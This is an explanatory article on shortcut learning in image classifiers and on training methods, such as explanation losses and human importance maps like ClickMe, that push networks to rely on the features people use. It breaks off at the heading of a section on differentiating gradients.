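# Training models to rely on the features people use, not only to be accurate

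## What does it mean for a model and a person to decide on the same features?

Most image classifiers learn from labelled images. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers so that its answers match the labels as often as possible. Developers usually measure success by task accuracy, the share of correct answers on images held back from training. Neither the training nor the measure takes account of which parts of an image led to the answer. Some researchers therefore propose that models should also base their answers on the features people use for the same task.

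In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, for example, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks modelled on several recently published COVID-19 detectors. Their 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection drawn from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital. The networks did very well on new images from the same two sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Maps of the most influential image regions often highlighted the laterality marker, a letter or token that shows which side of the patient is which. The style of these markers differed between the two sources. To test the markers' influence, the researchers swapped those of a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted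 odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

A property of the input is a decision-relevant feature if changing it changes the decision, so the marker is one. It is also a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the intended task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) lists other names for shortcuts, including "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. Shortcuts fail under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets later. In Spain, for example, the style of the marker no longer correlated with the disease.

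How much can a shortcut be worth? Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, worked with two hospital systems, one where 34.2% of X-rays had a pneumonia label and one where 1.2% did. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is guessing. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, without any regard to the image, gave an AUC of 0.861. They then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases fell between the two hospitals. With equal shares, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from a third. With 99% of the cases at one hospital, it scored 0.899 at home and 0.641 at the third. The shortcut improved the result on the test that developers usually run and worsened the one that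 matters to a new hospital. (The study's well-known heat maps of a metal token in the corner of the X-ray come from a separate network, which the researchers trained to name the hospital. That the pneumonia network used the token is a reasonable inference, but they did not measure it.)

Testing at another hospital does not catch every shortcut either. Chest drains are a treatment for a collapsed lung, so at every hospital they mark patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network for this condition that reached an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them, which come from the patients who still need the diagnosis.

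### Same answers, different reasons

The trouble starts with the loss, the number that training tries to make small. For a model $f$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, images $x_n$ and labels $y_n$, it is an average of the form

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_n),\, y_n\big)$$

where $\ell$ penalises a wrong or unconfident answer. The image enters this formula only by way of the output $f_\theta(x_n)$. Two models with the same outputs on every training image therefore have exactly the same loss, whatever led to those outputs. More images from the same source do not help if the shortcut holds in those images too.

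*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these training images, since the network could go by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. Test images with the same arrangement cannot show which rule it learned. When the researchers moved the objects, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned location. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same pattern detectors at every position.

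The loss can even be lower for the model that relies on the wrong feature. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan added a small coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. They trained one network on images where the colour matched the digit and another on images where the colour was random. When tested on images with matching colours, the first network got 99.6% right and the second 98.1%. On images with random colours, the first dropped to 46.1% and the second stayed at 98.1%. Choosing the more accurate network on the matched images would therefore have meant choosing the one that depended on the square.

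### Responses, features and algorithms

In 2022, Philippe Schyns, a psychologist at the University of Glasgow, and colleagues described three degrees of equivalence between a network and a human brain. Equivalence of responses requires the same answer to the same input, which is what researchers mostly test. Equivalence of features also requires that the same properties of the stimulus produce those answers. Equivalence of algorithms further requires that the network and the brain process the shared features in the same way. According to a statement on the paper in Medical Xpress (2022), people who don't look beyond responses may have only "the illusion that the system is working".

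Training a model to rely on human features aims to raise feature agreement, the degree to which the features a model relies on match those people rely on. In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe a photograph that a person and a network both label "horse", but the network does so because horse pictures in its database carried a watermark. They argue that researchers should establish shared features before comparing how a brain and a network process them, since the two may otherwise be processing different things. They also point out that two people can give the same answers from different features. "The features people use" is therefore already a summary across people.

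Requiring the model and the person to use the same algorithm is a much stronger demand. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites the cognitive scientists David Marr and Zenon Pylyshyn for the point that many different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. A hospital probably doesn't need the algorithms to match, because a network that responds to clouding in the lungs and ignores the marker should remain accurate in Valencia whether or not its computations resemble a radiologist's.

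Feature agreement has two parts. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) separates where the important features are in an image from how the viewer combines them into a decision. A picture in Geirhos and colleagues' paper shows why both matter. It has the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant, and standard networks label it "elephant". A map of the regions that matter to such a network could cover the animal's body, just as a person's map would. The two maps would then agree almost perfectly, even though the network was responding to texture and the person to shape. Most of the proposed training methods work with maps, so they act directly on where the important features are and only indirectly on how the network uses them.

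### Maps of what matters to a model

Researchers measure agreement between a model and people by comparing two maps. An importance map, made from people's clicks, gaze or annotations, shows how much each part of an input matters to them. An attribution map, computed from the model, shows how much each part contributes to the model's output. Three methods of computing attribution maps recur in this literature.

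The input gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel: how much would the output move if this pixel changed very slightly? It is cheap, and Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, notes that it describes the model's decision boundary directly. Its weakness appears far from that boundary. Take a yes/no classifier that turns a raw score $z$ into a probability $p$ with the standard logistic function. Then

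$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p\,(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

and the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. On the images where the model is surest, the gradient can be close to zero at the very pixels that the answer depends on.

Grad-CAM works on a late layer of a convolutional network, where each channel is a coarse grid showing how strongly a learned pattern responds in each part of the image. The method weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive values. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* includes a Grad-CAM map of another COVID-19 classifier, and the map highlights the letter "R" that marks the patient's right side. These maps miss fine detail. Zech and colleagues used a closely related method on images 224 pixels wide, and their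 maps were seven cells by seven, so each cell covered 32 by 32 pixels.

Occlusion is the most direct of the three. It measures how far the output moves when part of the input is covered. It misleads when several parts carry the same evidence, because covering any one of them changes little, so all of them appear unimportant. In Zech and colleagues' hospital-naming network, for example, an average of 36 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the metal token alone would probably have made little difference.

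Since each method has its blind spots, a map can look right and be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating plausibility from fidelity, which they call faithfulness. Plausibility is how well an attribution map matches what people expect to see, and fidelity is how well it reflects what drives the model's output. Suppose the map for a COVID-19 classifier covered the lungs, but swapping the markers still moved the predicted odds. The map would be plausible, because a radiologist would approve of it, but its fidelity would be poor.

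Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people cannot settle fidelity, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the map. The usual tests instead erase the parts of the input that the map ranks highest to see whether the decision changes, or keep only those parts to see whether it stays the same. These tests assume that the parts contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report but do not endorse. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes fidelity as an open validation problem, with different tests supporting different conclusions across tasks and models.

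Plausibility is easy to score. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) observes that researchers often score it by the overlap between the model's highlights and human ones. This overlap is also the most common measure of feature agreement, but it is good evidence of agreement only to the extent that the highlights faithfully show which features the model uses. Much of the dispute over these training methods is about that condition.

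### The proposal as an objective

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give the general form of the proposal, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{task}}\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda\, D\big(A(f_\theta, x),\, H\big)$$

Here $A$ is the attribution map, $H$ is the human guidance (an importance map or an outline of the relevant object), and $D$ measures the mismatch between them. This added term is called the explanation loss. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much extra task loss the developer will accept for a better match, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training. Other versions of the proposal change the training images instead of the maps.

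Bang and colleagues' two digit classifiers show how $\lambda$ affects which network is preferred. Let the mismatch $D$ be one minus the overlap between map and digit, where overlap is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The network that depends on the coloured square has an error rate of 0.004 and a mismatch of 0.913, while the one that depends on the digit has an error rate of 0.019 and a mismatch of 0.706. The first is better on error alone, but adding $\lambda D$ to the error rate favours the second once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.07, which is the difference in error (0.015) divided by the difference in mismatch (0.207). This threshold is only an illustration, because real training uses smooth losses rather than raw error rates.

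Choosing between two finished networks in this way is easier than training one. During training, the network can lower $D$ by relying on the digit, or by changing its map while still relying on the square. According to Ross, constraining explanations should change the underlying behaviour if the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully. Dembinsky and colleagues treat whether this happens as an empirical question.

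The idea comes mainly from machine learning and vision science. In machine learning, Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez published a method in 2017 that penalises input gradients in regions an annotator has marked as irrelevant. Ross argued for it by noting that people usually teach each other with explanations as well as examples, because examples alone leave many tasks ambiguous. Work on "annotator rationales", in which people mark the evidence for a label, goes back at least to 2007, but Ross found it tied to particular domains or model types. In vision science, Fel and colleagues compared 84 networks with human observers in 2022 to test whether networks see as people do, and proposed a training routine, the neural harmonizer, to bring the two closer.

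Researchers in both lines sometimes call their aim "alignment", but the word more often refers to the separate project of giving AI systems human values or goals. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) belongs to that project. It fits models to individual people's judgements about who should receive a donor kidney, so the human judgement is itself what the model should learn. By contrast, whether a patient has pneumonia does not depend on anyone's preferences. The human guidance only shows where in the image the evidence lies, and a radiologist can be wrong about that. Geirhos and colleagues add that developers in medicine may intend to improve on human performance, in which case they do not always want a model to match the human decision rule.

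## Do accurate models come to use the features people use?

An explanation loss would be unnecessary if networks came to rely on the features people use simply by becoming more accurate. For several years, this seemed possible. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, recall that early deep networks that recognised objects more accurately also had internal activity that better predicted the firing of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a primate brain region involved in object recognition. But similar activity doesn't show that a network and a person use the same features to recognise an object. Testing this requires a record of the features people use.

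### Recording human features

The classical method for finding the features people use is reverse correlation. An experimenter varies a stimulus at random over many trials, records the person's decisions, and works out which variations went with which decisions. This identifies features that affect decisions, but slowly. Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017), in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, note that it typically takes thousands of trials per person even for faces and synthetic objects, which vary little in shape, and they judged it impractical for photographs of ordinary things. Eye tracking is also expensive at scale. Researchers usually record it while people view images without a task, so a fixation doesn't necessarily show that the spot helped the viewer recognise anything.

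Clicktionary is a game for two people who cannot talk to each other. The teacher sees a photograph and the student sees a blank screen. Once the teacher clicks, patches of it measuring 18 by 18 pixels appear on the student's screen wherever the teacher moves the mouse, until the student types the object's name. Each patch has to fall close to the one before, so the teacher cannot sketch an outline with scattered patches. Pairs compete to use the fewest patches. The importance map is the average number of patches on each pixel across all pairs. On a picture of glasses, for example, the frame scored higher than the lenses.

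These maps correlated at only 0.14 with maps of where people look in the same images when they have no task. They also hide differences between pairs, since pairs who needed few patches produced more concentrated maps than pairs who needed many.

Pairing players online was too slow to cover more than a few hundred images, so *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) replaced one player with a network. In its game, ClickMe, a person saw an image with its category written above it and painted the parts most informative for recognising it. A network classified a version that contained only the painted parts. The round ended when the right category was among the network's top five guesses, or after seven seconds. Players earned more points for faster rounds, and high scorers won prizes. The game drew 1,235 players, who made 472,946 maps of 196,499 images from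 ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs for training image classifiers.

Players earn points for clicks that help the network, so over hundreds of rounds they might learn to mark the features the network uses instead of the ones they use themselves, which would bias the data. Time ran out in 47% of rounds, and the player earned nothing. The researchers sensibly kept the maps from those rounds, because dropping them would have selected for clicks that suited the network. They also ran all the Clicktionary images through ClickMe and found that the maps from the two games correlated strongly.

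The researchers also tested the ClickMe maps on people. They flashed partly hidden images at 120 participants, who had to say quickly whether each one contained an animal. When the researchers used ClickMe maps to choose which parts to reveal, participants reached their best performance once 40% of the marked features were visible, which was 6% of the image's pixels. With maps of what draws attention, they needed the full image. Players mark only what they believe is informative, but the parts they mark are enough for other people to tell whether an image contains an animal.

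If some bias remains, it pulls the human maps towards the features of VGG16, the early convolutional network used in the game. That would raise the scores of similar networks, so it cannot explain why networks in general agree poorly with people, but it could make newer designs look worse than older ones.

### Scoring the match

To compare a human map with a network's, researchers rank the pixels of each map by importance and correlate the ranks. For $n$ pixels without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

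$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s ranks in the two maps. It is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Since only the order counts, it doesn't matter that clicks and gradients come in different units.

People's maps do not match each other perfectly, so a network's correlation with them should be judged against the noise ceiling, the best agreement with people that a model could show given how much people agree with each other. Fel and colleagues estimated it for ClickMe by splitting the players into two random groups a thousand times and correlating the two groups' average maps. The mean was 0.66, and they divided every network's correlation by it. For Clicktionary, the correlation between halves had been 0.88 in one experiment and 0.79 in another. ClickMe has only about 2.4 maps per image,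 so its lower figure probably reflects the small number of players per image more than real differences between them.

Their 2022 comparison of 84 networks used input gradients as attribution maps. DenseNet121, a convolutional network, came closest to people at 38% of the ceiling, a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate network, got 85.8% of ImageNet images right but reached only 22% of the ceiling, the same as BagNet33, which gets 63% right. People had mostly marked the faces of animals and the working parts of objects, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks' maps included more of the background. The average of all ClickMe maps, which is concentrated near the centre of the picture, serves as a control. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched people's maps better than this one fixed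 map did.

Fel and colleagues also found the decline when they used the Clicktionary maps, which pairs of people made without a network. The bias towards VGG16 therefore can't be the whole cause, although Clicktionary covers only 200 of the images. They also trained networks on ClickMe maps with their neural harmonizer, and these networks matched people better without losing accuracy, so the decline isn't inevitable.

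Dividing by 0.66 somewhat overstates every network's score. That figure comes from comparing the maps of two halves of the players, but each network's map is compared with the average over all players, which is less noisy. If the noise in the two halves is independent, the standard correction puts the reliability of the full map at $2(0.66)/(1+0.66) \approx 0.80$, and a noise-free model could reach $\sqrt{0.80} \approx 0.89$. Dividing by 0.89 instead lowers DenseNet121's score from 38% to 28%. The order of the networks stays the same because every score is divided by the same number.

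### Agreement rises, then falls

The 2025 paper by Linsley and colleagues extended the comparison to hundreds of networks from a decade of computer vision. Agreement with ClickMe maps rose with accuracy up to a point, then dropped steeply as accuracy increased further. Agreement was highest for a Wide ResNet50 with adversarial training, which means training on images with tiny changes chosen to fool the network. Its maps captured about half of the variance in the human maps. This figure is not directly comparable with DenseNet121's 38%, because explained variance is a squared correlation and the 2025 maps came from smoothed gradients.

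Recordings from monkeys showed the same pattern. On a public benchmark called Brain-Score, networks predicted the activity of inferotemporal neurons better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, then worse as it rose further. EVA-02, a 2023 network that is more accurate than people on a more carefully labelled version of ImageNet, predicted this activity no better than a small network from 2019.

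Agreement with ClickMe maps correlated with the amount and kind of training data and with the training routine among the less accurate networks, but not among the more accurate ones. Linsley and colleagues suggest that the newest networks gain their last points of accuracy from background textures, statistics of the whole image and even printed labels, which people mostly ignore. That fits what is known about shortcuts, but it is an interpretation. The comparison is a correlation across finished networks that differ in many ways at once, and nobody removed the textures to see whether accuracy fell. Thomas Serre of Brown University co-authored both games and the 2022 and 2025 comparisons, so a replication by another group would be especially useful.

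### Can gradient maps mislead about large networks?

This evidence all depends on attribution maps, and the measured agreement with people varies greatly with the method used to compute them. In the Clicktionary study, Linsley and colleagues computed maps of a single network, VGG16, in three ways. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers to divide it among the pixels, gave a correlation of 0.33 with the human maps. A gradient-based sensitivity analysis gave 0.03. Class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, gave 0.10 and 0.06 in two experiments, even though the researchers had picked the version that matched people best. The network's features were the same throughout. If gradients describe recent networks less well than older ones, agreement could seem to fall even when the features people and networks use have not changed.

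*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the decline remains after shrinking the maps by a factor of 16, which averages out most pixel-to-pixel noise, so noisier gradients in large networks probably don't explain it. Vanishing gradients on confident answers are also a less serious problem here than they seem. In a yes/no classifier the factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every pixel of an image, so it shrinks the whole map without changing how the pixels rank. A more serious worry is that a network may respond quite differently to the removal of a whole ear or wheel than its gradient suggests.

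The result can also depend on how similarity is measured. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution maps with human gaze on images of birds, chest X-rays and faces. For Vision Mamba, a recent design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, one measure showed almost complete overlap between map and gaze, while the linear correlation was close to zero. The study also used a different attribution method for each type of network, so its ranking of the network types partly reflects differences between the methods.

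Fel and colleagues ran a test that uses no attribution maps of networks. They took 100 pictures of animals and 100 of other things and showed only the pixels that Clicktionary ranked as most important, varying the share shown from 1% to 100%. Each of 199 participants had 550 milliseconds to see an image and press "animal" or "not animal". With so little time, people must rely mainly on the first fast pass through the visual system, which is the part that most networks resemble best. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers counted an answer as "animal" if the network's top category was an animal. They then compared how quickly accuracy rose as more of the important features became visible.

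Again, the more accurate networks were further from people. One accurate network, a vision transformer, needed more of the features than people did to reach the same relative accuracy. This evidence is stronger than the maps because it rests on decisions about altered images. But the visible pixels sat on a background of scrambled noise that was probably not in the networks' training data, and some networks may have failed because of the noise. Oddly, the closest match to people was BagNet33, which adds up evidence from small patches and ignores how they are arranged, so a network can evidently match the curve without recognizing objects as people do.

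### The same choice for different reasons

We can also describe what a decision depends on in terms other than pixels. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used a task in which the goal is to choose the odd one out from pictures of three objects. They had 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects, and they computed VGG16's choices from its activations. Each image produces a list of activations $z$ in a late layer. The pair with the largest product $z_i^\top z_j$ is treated as the most similar, and the remaining image is the odd one out.

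They then fitted a small set of dimensions to people's choices and another to the network's, so that objects' positions on them predicted which pair would go together. People's choices required 68 dimensions and the network's 70. Two experts, who did not know which dimensions came from people and which from the network, classified each as visual, such as "round" or "green", semantic, such as "food", or a mixture. Most human dimensions were semantic, while those of this network and four others were more often visual or mixed. Even when a human dimension and a network dimension seemed to match, they could differ on particular images. The network's "animal" dimension gave low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh.

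To find out which dimensions the choices depended on, the researchers deleted one dimension at a time and recorded how the predicted choice changed, much as occlusion does with pixels. In a sizeable share of cases, the person and the network made the same choice but relied on different dimensions. People's preference for semantic dimensions was even stronger in this analysis than in the dimensions overall. Comparing only the overall similarities would have missed this, since the two sets correlated fairly well, at 0.55.

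Better training data seems to help a little. CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, had a smaller visual bias than the other networks but still had one. The comparison with people may depend on the task, however. Judging which of three objects does not belong invites people to think about what the objects are for. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely on visual properties much more when they recognise an object at a glance.

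Faces allow a tighter test, because a computer model can generate them from known measurements. Daube and colleagues used such a generator to test whether networks that predict human behaviour equally well also rely on the same features. Fourteen participants saw six random faces on each of 1,800 trials, picked the one most like a particular colleague and rated the likeness. The researchers had trained five networks with the same basic architecture on about three million generated faces, each for a different task. One network identified the person, for example, and another reconstructed a front view of the face from an image at any angle. For each participant, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicted the ratings from a network's activations.

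The networks trained to reconstruct images predicted the ratings best, and they did so using the same three-dimensional shape features that drove the participants' ratings on the same trials. Networks trained to name or tell apart identities predicted the ratings less well. Daube and colleagues suggest that a few isolated features are enough for that task. Training for accurate labels was therefore not the best way to get networks to use the features people use, even when the architecture and images were the same.

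But a very simple model came close to the winners. It predicted the ratings from a statistical summary of the raw pixels, and on these images it even seemed to use the same shape features. Reverse correlation began to separate them, since the faces that the best network "remembered" resembled the participants' more closely. The clear difference came only under distribution shift. The researchers turned the faces by 30 degrees, aged them to 80 or changed their sex, and had 12 other people identify them. The pixel summary failed when the faces turned, while the best network's answers stayed closer to people's. (On aged faces the pixel summary was slightly ahead.)

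### Are networks' mistakes becoming more human?

There is a rival reading of the record, and Linsley and colleagues mention it themselves: as networks have become more accurate, their decisions and even their patterns of errors have come to resemble people's. The usual measure is error consistency. Suppose a person and a network are right on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the images. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on a share $p_e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. With an observed share $p_o$, error consistency is

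$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two viewers who are each right on 90% of images would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them. If they do so on 90%, $\kappa$ is 0.44.

Early results were mixed. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared sixteen convolutional networks with people and found that more accurate networks made more human-like errors on silhouettes but less human-like errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The networks also agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other. Among later models, *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) found the most human-like errors so far in Imagen, a system built to generate images from text and never trained to classify them. Imagen's errors were more human-like than those of ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer, but people still agreed with each other considerably more than Imagen agreed with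 them.

*LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images for models trained on web-scale data, reports error consistency between models and people of 0.15 to 0.45 and concludes that the differences are still large. They are large relative to the theoretical maximum of 1, but *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that error consistency between two people is only about 0.39 on an older benchmark. The images differ, so the figures cannot be compared exactly, but the best models may be closer to people on this measure than 0.45 out of 1 suggests.

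The two trends can both be real. Error consistency compares responses, and some images are hard for anyone. If a dog is half out of the frame, a viewer who goes by the face and one who goes by the fur may both get it wrong. The formula corrects for overall accuracy but not for the difficulty of single images. It also ignores which wrong answer each viewer gave. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out that there are many ways to be wrong, so two viewers can miss the same image for quite different reasons. Growing consistency is therefore weak evidence of shared features. Inconsistent answers are more informative, because two viewers who used the same features in the same way would give the same answers.

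### Robust and hybrid networks

The network that agreed best with ClickMe maps had adversarial training, so it was reasonable to hope that such networks had learned human categories. To test this, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and searched for images on which two of them confidently disagreed. They assigned each classifier in a pair a different category, such as "lion" and "race car", and adjusted the input of an image generator until both classifiers were confident in their assigned categories. This produced 1,008 strange but object-like pictures. Sixty participants then chose between the two categories, with ten people judging each picture.

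Each classifier agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to expose it, where chance is 50%. The classifiers did no better even on pictures where all ten participants agreed. By contrast, the majority answer of the other participants matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The method did not guarantee this result. If one of the classifiers had matched human judgement, people would have sided with it against its rival, and it would have scored 85.5% to 87.9%, according to a simulation.

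Searching for a model's worst cases is a harsh test that researchers cannot apply to individual people in the same way. The fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. On average they agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Neither accuracy nor robustness predicted which of the 17 came closest to people. The study shows that good agreement on maps, where the Wide ResNet50 led, does not mean that robust networks in general draw the boundaries between categories where people do. It included no ordinary classifiers, so it does not show that adversarial training fails to help. The search needs only a classifier's output probabilities, so researchers could also run it on commercial systems whose gradients they cannot access.

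Imagen's human-like errors point to another route, which is to train networks to model images as well as label them. Comparisons between finished systems cannot settle whether this helps, since Imagen differs from a classifier in size, data and design too. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite work in which blurring the input of an ordinary classifier reproduced part of the apparent advantage. Their own experiment changes only the goal of training. An image classifier produces a score $f(x)[y]$ for each category $y$. The relative sizes of these scores give the probability of each label, and the sum of their exponentials can serve as an unscaled estimate of how probable the image $x$ is. One network can therefore learn both tasks by maximising

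$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, c\, \mathcal{L}_G + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_D$$

where $\mathcal{L}_D$ rewards correct labels, $\mathcal{L}_G$ rewards a good model of the images and $c$ keeps the two on a comparable scale. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives an ordinary classifier, and $\alpha = 1$ a purely generative model. They trained networks at eleven values of $\alpha$ and compared them with people on six benchmarks.

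A mixture of classification and image modelling did best on every benchmark. Agreement with ClickMe maps peaked at $\alpha = 0.3$, where the model's maps focused more tightly on the parts people had marked, and then declined. This is plausibly because local texture is often enough to label an image correctly, while modelling whole images also requires accounting for shape. With too much weight on image modelling, the network captures less of what distinguishes the categories.

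It is harder to tell how much of the gain on ClickMe comes from a change of features. The generative part of the training repeatedly follows gradients of the network's output with respect to its input, and gradient attribution maps consist of the same kind of gradient, so the maps may have become tidier partly for that reason. The best mixture also depended on the benchmark. The network whose uncertainty about ambiguous images was most like people's had $\alpha = 0.8$, while $\alpha = 0.3$ gave the best maps, so a developer who chose the mixture for one kind of agreement would lose some of the other.

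## How can a training loss reward agreement with human features?

Mixing image modelling into training moved networks' maps closer to people's, but only as a side effect. An explanation loss directly penalizes the mismatch between them. Published versions differ in which attribution map they use, what people have to mark and how they measure the mismatch.

### Penalising gradients on irrelevant inputs

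In the version by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, people mark what should not matter. For training example $n$ and input $d$ (a pixel, say), the annotation $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the input is irrelevant to the answer and 0 otherwise. The loss has three terms:

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \lambda_1 \underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} \;+\; \lambda_2 \underbrace{\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{small parameters}}$$

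The first term is cross-entropy, the usual task loss for classifiers. $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, so the term is small when the network is confident and right. The second term adds up the log probabilities of all classes, takes the gradient of that sum with respect to each input, and squares the gradients for the inputs marked as irrelevant. The third term is weight decay, which is common in ordinary training and keeps the parameters small. An example without annotations has $A = 0$ everywhere and adds nothing to the second term, so annotated and unannotated examples can go into the same training set.

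Ross and colleagues penalized large gradients on irrelevant inputs rather than rewarding large gradients on relevant ones. The right gradient for an irrelevant input is zero, but nobody knows in advance how large the gradient for a relevant input should be, and a confident model should often have small gradients even there. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the pixels marked as irrelevant, because annotators make mistakes. With a penalty, a network can still use a wrongly marked pixel if doing so improves its answers enough to outweigh the penalty.

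A model with two inputs shows how the terms trade off. Let $x_1$ be the evidence of a lesion in an X-ray, negative when the lung looks clear. Let $x_2$ be 1 if the laterality marker has the style typical of positive cases and $-1$ if it has the other style. The model computes the logit, or raw score, $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the logistic function turns it into a probability of disease $p$. With two classes, the sum of the log probabilities is $\log p + \log(1-p)$. Its derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $(1-2p)\,w_2$, so the penalty on the marker is

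$$(1-2p)^2\,w_2^2$$

Now take a patient who has the disease, with a faint lesion and the typical marker, so $x = (0.2,\, 1)$. One model relies mostly on the marker and the other only on the lesion:

| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | $p$ | Cross-entropy | Penalty | $p$ with the marker reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.56 | 0.14 |
| (2, 0) | 0.60 | 0.513 | 0 | 0.60 |

The marker model has the lower cross-entropy because it gives the right answer a higher probability. The lesion model has the lower total loss only when $0.105 + 2.56\lambda_1$ exceeds 0.513, which requires $\lambda_1$ to be above about 0.16. The last column shows the same patient at a hospital that uses the other marker style ($x_2 = -1$). The marker model misses the disease there, while the lesion model gives the same answer as before.

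The penalty is zero at $p = 0.5$, whatever the value of $w_2$. The marker model gives $p = 0.5$ for an X-ray with $x = (-2,\, 1)$. Reversing the marker on that image would change $p$ to 0.02, so the penalty can be zero even where the marker strongly affects the prediction. This does little harm in the marker model, because the penalty on other images still applies to the same $w_2$. It matters more in a deep network, whose gradient can vary from image to image. Using only the log probability of the predicted class would avoid this problem, but it would reduce the penalty in the table from 2.56 to 0.04, because that gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident. Ross and colleagues tried both and found them comparable, with the sum slightly more stable.

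The model can also lower the penalty by becoming less confident. If training starts from the weights (1, 2) with $\lambda_1 = 0.16$, the first step on this patient reduces both weights, though it reduces the marker's about thirty times as much as the lesion's.

Developers usually choose a setting like $\lambda_1$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out images. This fails if the held-out images contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are roughly equal. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger value made the cross-entropy negligible, and the network did no better than guessing.

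Their best-known test, Decoy MNIST, adds a grey square to a random corner of each handwritten digit. In the training images the shade depends on the digit, and in the test images it is random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but 55% of the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, matching a network trained on digits without squares.

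Another test used tiny coloured images that could be classified perfectly by checking either whether the four corners were all the same colour or whether the three pixels at the top middle were all different colours. Networks trained normally learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, the network learned the other rule. This took about 1,000 annotated images, 5% of the training set, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them. These networks were very small, and the researchers had planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew exactly which pixels to mark.

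### The cost of differentiating a gradient

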